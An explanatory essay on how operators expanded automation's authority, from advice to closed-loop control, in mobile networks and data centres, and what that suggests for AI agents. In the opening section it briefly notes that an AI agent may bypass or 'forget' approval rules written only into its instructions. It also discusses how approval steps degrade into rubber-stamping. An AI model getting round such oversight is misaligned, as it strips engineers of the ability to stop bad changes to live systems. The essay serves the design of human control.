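# How organizations expand automated systems' permissions: from advice to closed-loop control in network operations, and what it predicts for AI agents

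## What does it mean to give an automated system more authority?

Mobile networks, data centres, cooling plants and power grids need constant adjustment, such as steering traffic around a broken cable, retuning a transmitter or turning down a chiller when the weather cools. The organizations that run these systems have long used software to help. At first, the software often only analysed the system and recommended an action, which an engineer carried out or ignored. Later, in many cases, the organization let the software act by itself. Companies now face the same decision about AI agents, programs that use large language models to investigate a fault over many steps and draft a fix for it.

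Having engineers approve changes takes time and costs money. We use "operational pressure" to mean the demands of cost, speed, workload and scale that count against requiring human approval. Requiring approval also gives an engineer the chance to stop a bad change.

Advisory automation is software that analyses a system and recommends actions but cannot carry them out. It lacks write access, which is permission to change a live system rather than only read its state. An organization can grant write access and still keep a person in charge by adding an approval step, where someone must accept a proposed action before it takes effect. An AI agent under either arrangement is a propose-only agent. It may investigate and draft changes, but a person must approve each one or carry it out.

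Software that only advises and software that acts after approval look much alike to the person making the decision, but they fail differently. Advisory software with a bug gives bad advice. Software with write access and a faulty approval step can change the system without anyone's consent, so it matters where the approval step sits. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible. An agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions.

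Telecoms engineers describe the move from advice to action as closing a loop. In a closed loop, software measures a system, decides on a change, makes it and measures again, with no person approving each change. ETSI's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2025) is the European edition of a standard for mobile networks that tune their own settings. It defines open-loop operation as the case where an update that the software proposes takes effect only after the operator responds, and closed-loop operation as the case where it takes effect without a response. (Control engineers elsewhere use "open loop" for a device that never checks its own results, like a toaster on a timer, but open-loop software in telecoms does check them.) A sister standard, 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)*, breaks the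 loop into steps. The software monitors measurements and alarms, analyses them and decides on an adjustment. The corrective action follows, either automatically or manually, and the monitoring continues.

ETSI also describes how an operator moves from an open loop to a closed one. At first, the software must stop at a pause point and wait for staff. Once staff trust its reliability, they remove the pause point, "all at once or gradually", and then check periodically that the network still meets its targets. If the results surprise them, they can go back to running the network by hand. This procedure doesn't require a better algorithm, since the software can produce the same proposals after the change as before it.

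### The dimensions of authority

Removing the approval step is the most visible way to give software more authority, but not the only one. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. In IMDA's example, one version of a software engineering agent can search and read any file to diagnose a problem but has no write access. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step. The first has more autonomy and the second has a larger action-space, so they can't sensibly be ranked by overall authority.

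Microsoft makes a similar separation in Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent that looks after services on its cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) The customer chooses the agent's run mode and, separately, its permissions. In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent with Reader access can look at resources, and one with Privileged access can also change them.

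The names of these settings don't fully describe what an agent can do on its own. An Autonomous agent with Reader access must still stop before restarting a server and borrow an administrator's permissions for that one operation. Review mode requires approval only for operations on the cloud infrastructure itself, so the agent can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls.

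IMDA's two axes are a good start, but they combine things that organizations adjust one at a time. It helps to ask separately which actions the software may take, how much of the system it may act on, how fast it may act, whose approval it needs, and who can stop it.

Organizations usually decide which actions to hand over to a system by considering how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. According to IMDA, Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests into three groups on that basis before giving an agent a different level of authority over each. The agent handles about 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and writes up a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include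 security changes.

The blast radius, or how much one wrong action can damage, depends on how much of the infrastructure an automated system's actions can reach. Microsoft has customers grant access by resource group, a named bundle of cloud resources. It recommends limiting write access to specific resource groups even when the agent is allowed to read the customer's entire subscription.

Speed matters because people need time to notice mistakes. If an agent restarts one server an hour, someone has time to see that the restarts are making things worse, but not if it restarts a thousand a minute. The usual remedy is a rate limit, which caps how many changes an automated system may make, or how much capacity it may affect, in a given time. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) lists such limits among the requirements for any agent that works on Google's live systems.

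Approval requirements also vary in strictness. Microsoft lets a standard user request an action from its agent, but only an administrator can approve one. A company could widen the agent's authority without changing the agent by making every on-call engineer an administrator. It could also let another program approve actions.

People can also keep the power to stop the system. Google's engineers can use what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act without approval across all of Google's systems. A veto is a weaker safeguard, because the software announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. The same person may review the same proposal under a veto or an approval step, but if nobody responds, the approval step leaves the system as it was, while the veto lets the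 change through.

These can vary independently, sometimes in opposite directions. An operator might drop the approval step for one kind of change and, on the same day, restrict the software to one building and one change an hour. Whether the software has gained authority depends on which of those limits mattered.

### Levels of automation

Researchers have nonetheless tried for decades to put automation on a single scale. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything.

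A single scale of automation is awkward for describing software that does nearly all of one task and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Advisory automation does a lot of the acquiring and analysing, may suggest an action, and does none of the carrying out. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to decide how far to automate each stage deliberately, because automation changes people's work as well as reducing it.

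Google's scale for operations software divides the work in much the same way and then puts the combinations in order. Each autonomy level is a grade that tells the reader which tasks software performs and which people perform. Papapanagiotou and colleagues lay the levels out as follows:

| Level | Tasks that software performs | Tasks that people perform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, Manual | Monitor | Investigate, Mitigate, Actuate, Self Direct |
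| L1, Assisted | Monitor, Investigate | Mitigate, Actuate, Self Direct |
| L2, Partial | Monitor, Investigate, Actuate | Mitigate, Self Direct |
| L3, High | All except Self Direct | Self Direct |
| L4, Full | All five | None |

Google's table differs slightly from the prose that accompanies it. The table has "Mitigate" where the prose has "Approval". "Approval" makes more sense, because at L2 a person decides whether to go ahead and the software then actuates the change. The last task, "Self Direct", is called "Multi-Step Resolution" in the descriptions of the levels, and means handling an incident that no single prepared action will fix. At L0, the table lists monitoring as automated, while the prose describes every activity as human. The table is probably more realistic, since hardly anyone runs a large service without automatic alarms.

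The older terms fit this scale fairly well. Advisory automation is L1. A propose-only agent is at L1 if a person carries out the change and at L2 if the person only approves it. ETSI's open loop covers L1 and L2, and the closed loop begins at L3.

### Taking a faulty link out of service

A small, common repair makes the levels easier to tell apart. In a data centre, switches and cables join racks of servers, usually with several parallel paths between any two points. Some of these links corrupt the packets of data they carry. In *Understanding and Mitigating Packet Corruption in Data Center Networks*, Zhuo, Ghobadi and colleagues (2017) examined 350,000 links in 15 working data centres and found that corruption affects fewer links than congestion does but causes heavier losses on them. They also found that a link's corruption rate stays stable over time, so a corrupting link probably won't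 recover on its own, as a congested one might.

The quick response is to disable the faulty link so that traffic takes other paths, and to send a technician later. This is a mitigation, an action that reduces the harm of a fault before anyone repairs the cause. Disabling too many links can overload the remaining paths or cut off a rack. A careful operator therefore enforces an invariant, a condition that must hold after every change, such as "every pair of racks stays connected".

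At L0, an alarm reports that errors on a link have passed a threshold. The engineer does everything else: reads the error counts, concludes that the cable is at fault, checks that neighbouring links can take the traffic, and types the command that disables the link.

At L1, the engineer receives a diagnosis along with the alarm. The software compares the error counts at both ends of the link, finds similar past cases, and recommends disabling the link because a connector is probably dirty. The engineer still makes the decision and types the command, so the software needs no write access.

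At L2, the engineer no longer types the command. The software prepares it, shows it to the engineer, and disables the link if the engineer approves. This saves the engineer perhaps a minute, but it is a much bigger change for security, because the software now has write access and the approval step is what stops it from acting on a wrong diagnosis.

At L3 the software checks the invariant itself, disables the link and tells the engineer afterwards. It may do so only for this well-understood kind of fault. If two neighbouring links are already down and the check fails, the software has to send the engineer a request, which puts it back at L2 for that case. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an automatic downgrade of this kind at Google when the risk looks high or the system is in an unusual state.

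L4 matters when the obvious fix fails. Suppose the software shuts down a link to stop packet loss, but packets are still being lost on the link next to it. L3 software has no other prepared action, so it alerts a person. L4 software would generate a new hypothesis, perhaps that the switch shared by both links is faulty. It would then restore the first link, move traffic off the switch, check whether the losses stop, and continue working on the problem until the network was healthy again.

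An automated system gains write access at L2 and no longer needs approval at L3. An organization at L2 can move to L3 without granting any new permissions, so this consequential step is easy to take.

The scale records who does each task but leaves out most of the other dimensions. Software allowed to disable one link an hour in one building is at L3, as is software allowed to disable any number of links in every data centre the company owns. A level also applies to a kind of action more than to a product. For example, Google's incident-response agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

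### Authority on paper and in practice

Levels, run modes and permissions describe formal authority, which can differ from who actually makes the decisions. If the engineer overseeing an L2 system approves two hundred link removals a week and has stopped reading them, the software is making the decisions and the approval step only adds a delay. The system is effectively at L3, and is probably worse than one moved there deliberately, because nobody has built the automatic capacity check that was supposed to replace the engineer's judgement.

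An automated system can also have less authority in practice than its brochure suggests. A network operator may buy software capable of closed-loop operation but keep the pause for human approval in place for years.

An organization needs some measurements to find out which situation it is in. IMDA suggests monitoring how often approvers overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Response times are easier to interpret, because someone who approves a page-long proposal in two seconds can hardly have read it. A low overrule rate is ambiguous, because the approval log looks the same whether the agent made no bad proposals or the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that a human reviewer stops, is zero. Microsoft advises customers to observe its agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous mode. That is reasonable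 advice if the approvers have been reading the proposals, but a month without a refusal doesn't show that they have.

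## How did mobile network operators let software change settings without asking?

A mobile network divides its coverage area into cells, each with a base station whose antennas serve the phones inside it. When someone travels, the network hands their phone over from one cell to the next. How well this works depends on each cell's settings, such as antenna tilt, the signal strength at which a handover starts, and the list of neighbouring cells that can take the phone. Engineers traditionally chose these settings by hand, often by trial and error, as Roy, Applegate and colleagues wrote in *Quantifying the Service Performance Impact of Self-Organizing Network Actions* (2016).

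Self-organizing networks (SON) are networks in which software tunes those settings. The idea entered the standards with 4G as a way to cut costs. The December 2008 version of the SON standard published by ETSI predicted that operators would need more base stations to cover the same area with 4G than with 3G. Operators also wanted to be free to buy base stations from several vendors. Software that did some of the planning and tuning would make this larger, more varied set of equipment cheaper to run. *Here Comes the SON* (2011), an announcement by the industry group 4G Americas, also promised lower operating costs, along with better performance at a time of "extraordinary demands on the network".

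The 2008 version already contained the procedure for removing the pause point, about a year before the first commercial 4G network opened. So the closed loop was the goal from the start, with the open loop as an intermediate stage. The standard has no rule for how much evidence an operator needs before trusting the software, such as a number of correct proposals in a row, so each operator has to decide for itself.

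### Balancing the load between two cells

Suppose cell A covers a railway station and cell B covers the streets next to it, with some overlap. At rush hour, A is nearly full and B is half empty. Phones in the overlap could use either cell, so the network would perform better if some of them moved to B.

Cell A can start moving phones immediately, because 3GPP lets an overloaded cell begin handovers while the receiving cell checks whether it has room. Engineers don't approve individual handovers and never could, since a busy network makes them constantly. SON raises the question of whether software may also change the rule that decides when handovers happen.

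A phone moves from cell A to cell B once B's signal, compared with A's, reaches a threshold. If A lowers the threshold, phones near the edge leave earlier. In 4G, according to 3GPP's *Mobility Parameters Information*, one cell can propose a change to another in steps of half a decibel, up to 10 decibels in either direction. B usually needs a matching change, or it will send the phones back.

The cells negotiate this change directly with each other. In the 5G version of the procedure, cell A sends cell B a proposed change and the reason for it, and cell B can reject the proposal and reply with the range it would accept. 3GPP also requires every automatic change to stay within a range that the operator's management system allows.

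The steps below follow 3GPP's general procedure for self-optimization, applied to the two cells with an adjustment of 2 decibels.

| Step | Open loop | Closed loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Software tracks the load on A and B | Same |
| Trigger | A misses its load target | Same |
| Propose | Hand over from A to B 2 dB earlier, and from B to A 2 dB later | Same |
| Confirm | An engineer accepts or rejects the proposal | No one |
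| Execute | Software stores the old thresholds and applies the new ones | Same |
| Check | Software watches both cells for a set period | Same |
| Fall back if the result is poor | An engineer may have to confirm the reversal | Software restores the old thresholds |
| Report | Software informs the operator | Same |

The modes differ in only two rows. The first is the approval step. If the engineer takes half an hour to respond, the crowd at the station may have gone home, and the change will suit traffic that no longer exists. The second, which is easier to overlook, is the reversal of a change that turns out badly. Requiring an engineer to confirm the reversal is meant to prevent harm, but the delay can prolong it.

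3GPP lets the operator decide case by case whether an open-loop function needs confirmation. An operator can therefore let software shift handover thresholds but require an engineer to approve changes to antenna tilt. It can also forbid load balancing in one direction, such as from a low-priority cell to a high-priority one, or set hours during which a function may not act. If load balancing between two particular cells keeps failing, the base station may also stop attempting it and notify the operator.

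### AT&T's national rollout

AT&T, one of the largest American operators, started working with an Israeli company called Intucell in April 2011. Intucell's software looked for towers with too many users. It instructed nearby towers to help carry the calls, or widened their coverage while the overloaded tower's coverage shrank. The software made these adjustments in real time. Engineers had previously made them by hand.

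The companies tried the software in California and Georgia. Intucell reported improvements of up to 10 percent in call retainability and 10 percent in throughput, and 15 percent less overloading, in an announcement quoted in Broadband Traffic Management's *AT&T Deploys Intucell SON Solution (Est. $55M Over 4 Years)* (2012). Based on these results, AT&T decided to deploy the software nationwide during 2012. Later that year Kris Rinne, AT&T's senior vice president of network technologies, said the rollout was complete, EE World reported. Going from first contact to a nationwide closed loop took less than two years.

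It isn't clear that AT&T ever ran this software in an open loop. Intucell's announcement compares it with manual adjustment, not with an earlier version that waited for approval. AT&T may have skipped the open-loop stage that the standard describes and relied instead on a regional trial, which limits any damage to the trial area without requiring approval for changes.

Retainability is the share of connected calls that end normally instead of dropping. A network that already completed more than 91 percent of its calls couldn't raise that share by 10 percent, so the 10 percent figure probably means 10 percent fewer dropped calls. Both companies also had an interest in reporting good results. Neither account describes what the trial regions were compared with, which matters because changes in traffic, weather and equipment during a trial can also affect call quality.

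Roy and colleagues, most of whom worked at AT&T, built a tool called Veracity to address this measurement problem. It learned from past data how service quality depends on traffic, handovers and radio conditions. After the SON software had acted, Veracity estimated what quality those conditions would normally have produced, and took the difference between that estimate and the quality users got as the effect of the software.

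They tried Veracity on two trials of SON features in a working network, covering 129 4G and 349 3G base stations. Over several days the software made hundreds of thousands of changes. The operator's engineers had already assessed both trials with an older tool, which compared the affected towers with others that the software hadn't changed. Veracity's results matched theirs on all eight measures of quality in the first trial but on only five in the second. In one of the disagreements, 4G download speeds had stayed flat, and the engineers had concluded that the software made no difference. Veracity counted this as an improvement because radio conditions had worsened, which should have reduced speeds.

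The results from two football stadiums were mixed. At one, with load balancing, a larger share of 4G calls connected and a smaller share dropped, even though interference was worse than on the comparison days. Load balancing had no significant effect on 4G download speed or any 3G measure. At the other stadium, analysis with an older tool attributed a fall in successful 4G connections to the software, while analysis with Veracity attributed it to heavier traffic. The paper omits the actual performance figures to protect the operator's data, so it shows that the software sometimes helped but not by how much.

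Even with detailed measurements and purpose-built tools, specialists disagreed afterward about whether a large batch of changes had helped. An engineer asked to approve a single change beforehand would have had much less information. The engineer could have caught a gross error, such as a threshold far outside the normal range, but a fixed limit would catch that too. For small, frequent adjustments like these, watching the result and reversing bad changes is probably a better check than asking someone to predict it.

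### Why engineers couldn't approve every change

Intucell itself emphasized speed. In a press release about its rollout at the Israeli operator Pelephone, it said that demand can spike within minutes, while engineers managing a network by hand work in cycles of days and weeks.

Even without the time pressure, there were too many changes for engineers to approve each one. A conservative assumption is that the software made 100,000 changes in the trials that Roy and colleagues studied. At one minute per change, an engineer would need nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to approve them all for a trial that lasted days and covered fewer than 500 base stations.

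National networks are far larger. *SON Isn't Just Network KPI Improvements Part 2* (Cisco, 2016) reported that Cisco's software had carried out 8 billion actions in one operator's network in twelve months, or 8,000 per cell. Cisco had by then acquired Intucell, in a deal that Light Reading put at $475 million. Cisco also gave the rate as 162 actions per second, although 8 billion a year is about 254 per second. Even at the lower rate, if each decision took ten seconds, the operator would need 1,620 people approving changes at all times.

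These totals are a little misleading as an argument against approval, though, because nobody was making 8 billion changes a year before the software arrived. The volume is partly a result of closing the loop. An operator that insisted on approval would have made fewer changes rather than hire thousands of engineers. The drawback of keeping approval is therefore that the network fits its traffic less well when it is adjusted less often.

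That drawback may be considerable where engineers are scarce. According to Cisco, radio engineers had time only for a "maintenance" level of work, and some antennas with remote-controlled tilt had kept the same tilt since their initial setup. Cisco was selling the remedy, so it had reason to choose striking examples. If they are at all typical, however, closed-loop software often adjusted settings that no engineer had been adjusting.

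Operators can have reason to adopt a closed loop to save money, even when a function doesn't need to be fast. 3GPP describes a centralized function that looks for gaps in coverage across the network and typically runs once every 24 hours. An engineer could easily review one cell's proposal in a day, but reviewing them all is hard because there are many cells and each decision takes expertise. 3GPP calls the manual search for coverage gaps time-consuming and costly.

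### What people do once the loop is closed

Engineers who no longer approve changes still set the software's goals. These goals matter in handovers, where a phone moves from one cell to another. If a phone on a fast train switches too late, the call drops, but switching phones too readily makes them bounce between cells and waste capacity. Reducing one problem can worsen the other, so 3GPP has the operator choose the balance and the software adjust the settings to achieve it.

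Engineers can also limit the software to options they have prepared. Some modern antennas can reshape a cell to follow demand. A base station that did this freely could make handovers to neighbouring cells unreliable, because the neighbours' settings assume a certain overlap. 3GPP therefore allows an operator to configure a limited number of shapes in advance and let the base station switch among them by itself, so a person in effect approves each shape once rather than every time it is used.

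Closed loops in the same network can interfere with each other. One function may tilt an antenna to fill a gap in coverage while another adjusts handovers on the assumption that the antenna stays put. *Autonomous network operations* (Johnston, Niemöller and colleagues, 2026), an article from the equipment maker Ericsson, distinguishes direct conflicts from indirect ones. In a direct conflict, two loops request different values for the same setting, which is fairly easy to detect. In an indirect conflict, each loop changes its own settings but harms the other's results, and the two can repeatedly undo each other's work. An engineer who approved every change might have noticed this pattern. Without that approval step, the operator needs explicit rules, and 3GPP's examples include ranking the functions by priority, freezing a setting for some time after a change, and reporting the conflict to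 the operator.

ETSI has tried to standardize this kind of supervision. In December 2017 it formed a group on "zero-touch" management, which eventually aims for a network that needs no human intervention after people have stated what they want. *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers* (Sprecher, 2021) describes the group's "governance" services, which let a human supervisor create a closed loop, start it, manage it over its lifetime, set the policies that steer it, and track its performance. The policies can state the conditions under which the loop may act on its own.

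The specification lets a loop that can't reach its goal escalate the problem to the superior loop that set the goal, so the problem may not reach a person. An operator that wants a human to be told about such failures has to arrange for it.

Sprecher, who was vice chair of the group, predicted that as more closed loops run safely, people will trust them more and the required level of "supervision/visibility will diminish". This goes further than the older SON standard, in which ETSI marks periodic monitoring by staff as a mandatory part of the procedure for closing the loop, with no provision for phasing it out.

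Operators can reasonably check a function less often after years of good results. Reducing visibility is harder to justify, because those results came from a particular network with particular traffic. When the operator adds a new frequency band or another closed loop, the old results become a less reliable guide to what will happen next, and the operator needs the measurements to find out. Sprecher's expectation may well be right about what operators will do, but it isn't evidence that doing so is safe.

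### Where operators stand in 2026

The telecoms industry measures its progress in automation with a scale from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers. *Achieving zero-touch networks with closed-loop automation* (Lam, 2023), an article from the consultancy Analysys Mason, describes the levels roughly as follows.

| TM Forum level | What the network's systems do |
| --- | --- |
| 0, manual management | Help with monitoring, while people carry out all changing tasks |
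| 1, assisted management | Execute certain repetitive sub-tasks that people configured in advance |
| 2, partial autonomy | Operate certain units automatically under predefined rules, in some conditions |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Sense changes in the environment and adjust to them, within certain domains |
| 4, high autonomy | Analyse and decide across domains, including by prediction |
| 5, full autonomy | Run closed loops across all services, domains and stages of a network's life |

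TM Forum's levels mostly measure how widely the automation reaches and how well it adapts, so they don't correspond to Google's L0 to L4, which are based on who does each task. TM Forum doesn't mention approval in its descriptions of the levels. A level 2 network can already contain closed loops, since a predefined rule may act automatically in one part of it. AT&T's load balancing could therefore have run unattended in a network that ranked low on TM Forum's scale. Conversely, a sophisticated system could diagnose faults across the whole network and still wait for an engineer before acting.

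In April 2023, Lam reported that most operators were still working towards level 2. China Telecom had already completed it and planned to reach level 3 within two years, level 4 between 2024 and 2025, and level 5 by 2030. The target dates for levels 3 and 4 have passed, but the targets don't show what was achieved, and the most recent descriptions of daily practice suggest much less autonomy than was planned.

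Zhang (2026), in an academic presentation from July, called manual tuning and verification by radio engineers the "dominant approach in practice". Johnston and colleagues, writing in February, described today's operations as "semi-automatic": scripts speed up repetitive work such as fault isolation and software rollouts, but an engineer interprets the data and decides which script to run. Neither work is a survey, so we can't tell from them what share of operators keep an approval step, or for which functions. Ericsson, the vendor behind the Johnston account, sells automation and benefits from making current practice look dated, but its description is much the same as that of Zhang, a researcher with different interests.

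One explanation for why manual tuning remains dominant more than a decade after AT&T's rollout is that the early closed loops were narrow. *I2BN* (Szilágyi, 2021), a paper from Nokia's research arm, described SON loops as hard-wired for particular uses. For broader goals, such as good service for connected cars across a district, engineers still had to plan the steps, check whether they worked, and redo at least part of the process by hand if they didn't. Szilágyi called this open-loop programming of the network.

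Zhang's account of the technical difficulties suggests that an operator that waits for evidence before closing the loop may wait indefinitely. A base station has many interdependent settings, so changing one alone can have a different effect from changing it along with others. Traffic, weather and users' movements obscure the results. Engineers respond by choosing conservative settings, which leaves many possible values almost untried. This is sensible for each engineer, but it means the operator never collects the data that would show whether software could safely choose those values.

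Some software recommends settings but leaves an engineer to approve them. *Auric* (Mahimkar, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that suggests settings for a new carrier, which here means an additional radio channel at a base station, by finding similar carriers already in use. It reached 96 percent accuracy on data from a working 4G network and went into production use. That accuracy is impressive for advice, but if a carrier had 50 settings, about two would be wrong on average. Adding a carrier is also planned work, so an engineer has time to review the suggestions, as they wouldn't during a surge in traffic at a stadium. Requiring approval therefore adds little delay and could prevent a fault that would otherwise persist.

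AI agents are now entering mobile network operations, and Ericsson's plans for them keep a person involved. In Johnston and colleagues' example, an engineer asks about a drop in performance, and the agent gathers the relevant details, proposes fixes, and makes the changes once the engineer tells it to. They also want people to be able to approve or override actions in sensitive parts of the network, and to pause the system or roll it back. This is a vendor's design, not a report of what operators have deployed, but the agent it describes waits for an engineer's instruction, while the industry's older software has been shifting traffic between cells unattended since 2012.

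The older software has the wider permission even though it is far less capable. Its actions come from a short list, the operator limits the size of each one, and the software can restore the previous setting if the result is poor. An agent that can propose any repair to any part of the network has none of these safeguards unless someone builds them.

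## How did cloud companies hand network repair to software?

Self-organizing networks retune working equipment, whereas data-centre operators used software to deal with equipment that had failed. Among tens of thousands of servers, switches and cables, something is always broken, and the usual first response is to restart the faulty part or take it out of service. Both actions are simple and normally reversible, so software was useful even when it could do little else.

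### Facebook's repair service

Facebook's repair software began as one engineer's scripts. In a 2011 post on Facebook's engineering blog, the engineer recalled that the infrastructure was growing too fast for the site reliability team to handle small, repetitive outages by hand. Each script repaired a particular kind of broken server, and the engineer used the time saved to write better scripts. Eventually the team asked the engineer to work on them full time, and they became a service called Facebook Auto-Remediation, or FBAR.

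Suppose a hard drive fails in a web server and the monitoring system raises an alert. FBAR, which constantly checks for new alerts, works out which repair steps apply and adds a job to a queue. It then runs a series of small programs, called plugins, in a set order. The first confirms that the hardware is damaged and classifies the fault as a hard-drive failure, so FBAR skips the checks for other faults, removes the server from production and flags it for a new drive. After a technician replaces the drive and marks the server as repaired, FBAR tests the server and returns it to production.

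The technician does the physical work but makes none of the decisions, which is the reverse of advisory automation. Nothing in the engineer's account suggests that FBAR ever only recommended repairs. The engineer probably watched the early scripts closely, but they made repairs from the beginning. The stated reason for building them was workload.

Two engineers maintained FBAR in 2011, and Facebook said the system did the work of about 200 full-time system administrators. Facebook didn't explain how it made that estimate, and it might never have hired 200 people for the job. By then FBAR managed more than half of Facebook's infrastructure, and other teams had begun writing plugins for their own services. Facebook also reported "dramatic increases in reliability" in services that came under FBAR's control, but gave no figures. This evidence may have persuaded other teams to adopt FBAR, but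 it came too late to have justified the original decision to let the scripts act.

Facebook didn't need much evidence for the original decision because it had designed most of its systems so that losing one server had little or no effect on users. If FBAR removed a healthy server by mistake, the company lost a little capacity until someone put the server back.

According to InfoQ (2020), FBAR later became the second of three tools in a longer repair process. MachineChecker finds faults and raises alerts, and FBAR runs scripts to fix them. If the scripts fail, Cyborg runs lower-level checks and, if the fault remains, opens a ticket for a person. According to a talk quoted by InfoQ, 94 percent of alarms were cleared without human intervention.

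### From one server to a whole rack

Workload was also the reason Facebook next wanted to automate maintenance that affects many servers at once, such as work on a rack, a network switch or a backup power unit. One rack can hold servers belonging to several teams. Facebook said in a later post that doing such maintenance daily would have interrupted dozens of teams, some of them several times a year.

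When FBAR's single-server routine ran on each server in the rack in turn, a service could run out of capacity partway through. The routine could also replace a server with a spare from the same rack, then have to replace the spare, and so on forever. When the routine ran on all the servers at once, each copy looked for a spare without accounting for the others, and the service could run out of capacity even faster. FBAR's good record with single servers was therefore weak evidence that it could safely handle a rack of forty.

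Facebook's engineers built a new layer on top of FBAR. It starts from a description of the planned work that specifies which servers it affects, whether they will lose power or only their network connection, when it begins and how long it lasts. The right response depends on the service. A web server can leave the pool for any length of time if enough others remain. A database replica can survive a short power cut, but if it loses its network connection for hours, it may fall too far behind to catch up, so replacing it beforehand is safer.

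Before changing anything, the software runs a "preflight check" on whether the unaffected servers have enough capacity. If they don't, the automatic process stops. Otherwise, the software sets aside any spares that the maintenance will affect, disables the affected servers, and confirms that they are out of use.

People use a scheduling tool called Dapper to handle the exceptions, which arise when the preflight check fails, when a service has no automation yet, or when someone has switched the automation off because the service is already having problems. If the automation fails partway, the service's owner must manually confirm that the servers are out of use before the maintenance continues. Facebook let its software act on far more equipment than before, but required people to intervene in cases where FBAR alone would have gone ahead. It later used the same arrangement for software releases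 and operating system upgrades.

### A month of automatic network repairs

Facebook also applied automatic repair to the network itself. Slides from Facebook (2015) list FBAR among the company's network tools and summarise the approach as "Engineers build robots, robots manage the network." Facebook (2017) said it automated the response to network failures to save time and reduce errors. The company faced similar problems when building new parts of its backbone, the network between its data centres. Manual procedures could not keep up with traffic growth, and Facebook found that pushing engineers to build faster led to more errors.

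The best public figures on the results come from *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (2018) by Meza, Xu and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook. They studied thousands of incident reports from 2011 to 2018 and also published data from the automatic repair software for 1 April to 1 May 2018.

| Device | Failures fixed automatically | Average wait before repair | Average repair time |
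| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rack switch (connects the servers in a rack) | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.91 seconds |
| Fabric switch (connects rack switches) | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.45 seconds |
| Core device (connects data centres) | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

Engineers assign each repair a priority, and the software leaves low-priority repairs until later. An engineer would have plenty of time to approve a repair that waits three days, so the main reason for automating repairs to rack and fabric switches must be to save labour rather than to make repairs faster.

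Fast repair matters much more for core devices, yet the software fixes the smallest share of their failures. Meza and colleagues say this is because many core devices run their vendors' software, which is incompatible with Facebook's repair tools. They don't mention any decision to keep people involved because of the devices' importance. Facebook's older network had the same limitation throughout, since its switches ran proprietary software and a person had to restart any that stopped responding.

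At least some of the failures counted as "fixed" probably still needed a person to repair them. Half of the automatic repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again, and another 32.4 percent restarted a configuration service whose backups had failed. For broken fans, which made up 4.5 percent, the software only collected the details and alerted a technician. For devices that had stopped responding altogether, another 4 percent, it collected the details and assigned the job to a technician.

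A company would also want to know much more than the 99.7 percent success rate before removing an approval step. Meza and colleagues don't report the number of failures, so the remaining 0.3 percent could be three switches or three hundred. They also don't report how often the same fault came back, how often a repair made matters worse, or how well engineers would have done on the same faults. The percentages may also exclude faults that the software never detected.

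According to Facebook's incident reports, devices in its older network design had 2.8 times as many incidents each in 2017 as those in its newer "fabric" design. Meza and colleagues credit the fabric's automatic repair and its ability to route around faults. That is plausible, but the fabric's switches were also newer and simpler, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from automatic repair. A change in manual practice had an even larger effect on one type of switch in the older network. Engineers added checks that traffic had been moved elsewhere before maintenance began, and the average time between incidents rose about a hundredfold from 2014 to 2016.

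Facebook still required code review for every change to network software or configuration, so another engineer read each change before it took effect. Engineers also typically tried configuration changes on a few devices first. Misconfigurations and software bugs together caused 25 percent of network incidents, compared with 13 percent for failing hardware, so Facebook had reason to keep reviewing these changes even while software restarted ports unattended.

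### Acting before anyone knows the cause

FBAR's plugins classify a fault before acting on it. This is easy for a dead hard drive but much harder for a network fault, whose symptoms can appear far from its source. *NetPilot* (2012), by Wu, Turner and colleagues at Microsoft and two universities, describes a system designed to act without a diagnosis.

Cloud companies started with six months of records from several working data centres, covering failures that users noticed or that affected revenue. Complete repairs could take days or weeks because they might require new parts, a software update or help from a vendor. Operators therefore tried to mitigate the failure by hand first, which took a median of about two hours. Simply restarting or disabling a switch or port could mitigate 62 percent of the failures, including the 23 percent whose cause was unknown. Most of the rest were configuration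 errors across several switches, which restarting could not fix.

Most of those two hours went into finding the right part to disable and checking that disabling it was safe. In one incident, two faulty links were corrupting packets. The switches in that network start forwarding a packet before checking it for errors, so the corrupted packets spread, and error rates on 28 links rose above 1 percent. A team of experienced operators took nearly three and a half hours to find the two faulty links, after ten unsuccessful attempts.

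NetPilot narrows down the suspects with arithmetic. A healthy link passes on corrupted packets but creates none. For each link *l*, the number of corrupted packets seen should therefore be

eₗ = pₗxₗ + Σ pₖxₖmₖₗ

where the sum runs over all the other links *k*. Here p is the number of packets on a link, x is the share of them that the link itself corrupts, and mₖₗ is the share of link k's packets that go on to cross link l. Switch counters supply e and p, and the network's layout and traffic give an estimate of m. Solving the equations for x shows which links are creating errors. If several solutions fit, NetPilot picks the one with the fewest faulty links. Wu and colleagues replayed the data from the three-and-a-half-hour incident, and NetPilot found both links in less than 15 minutes.

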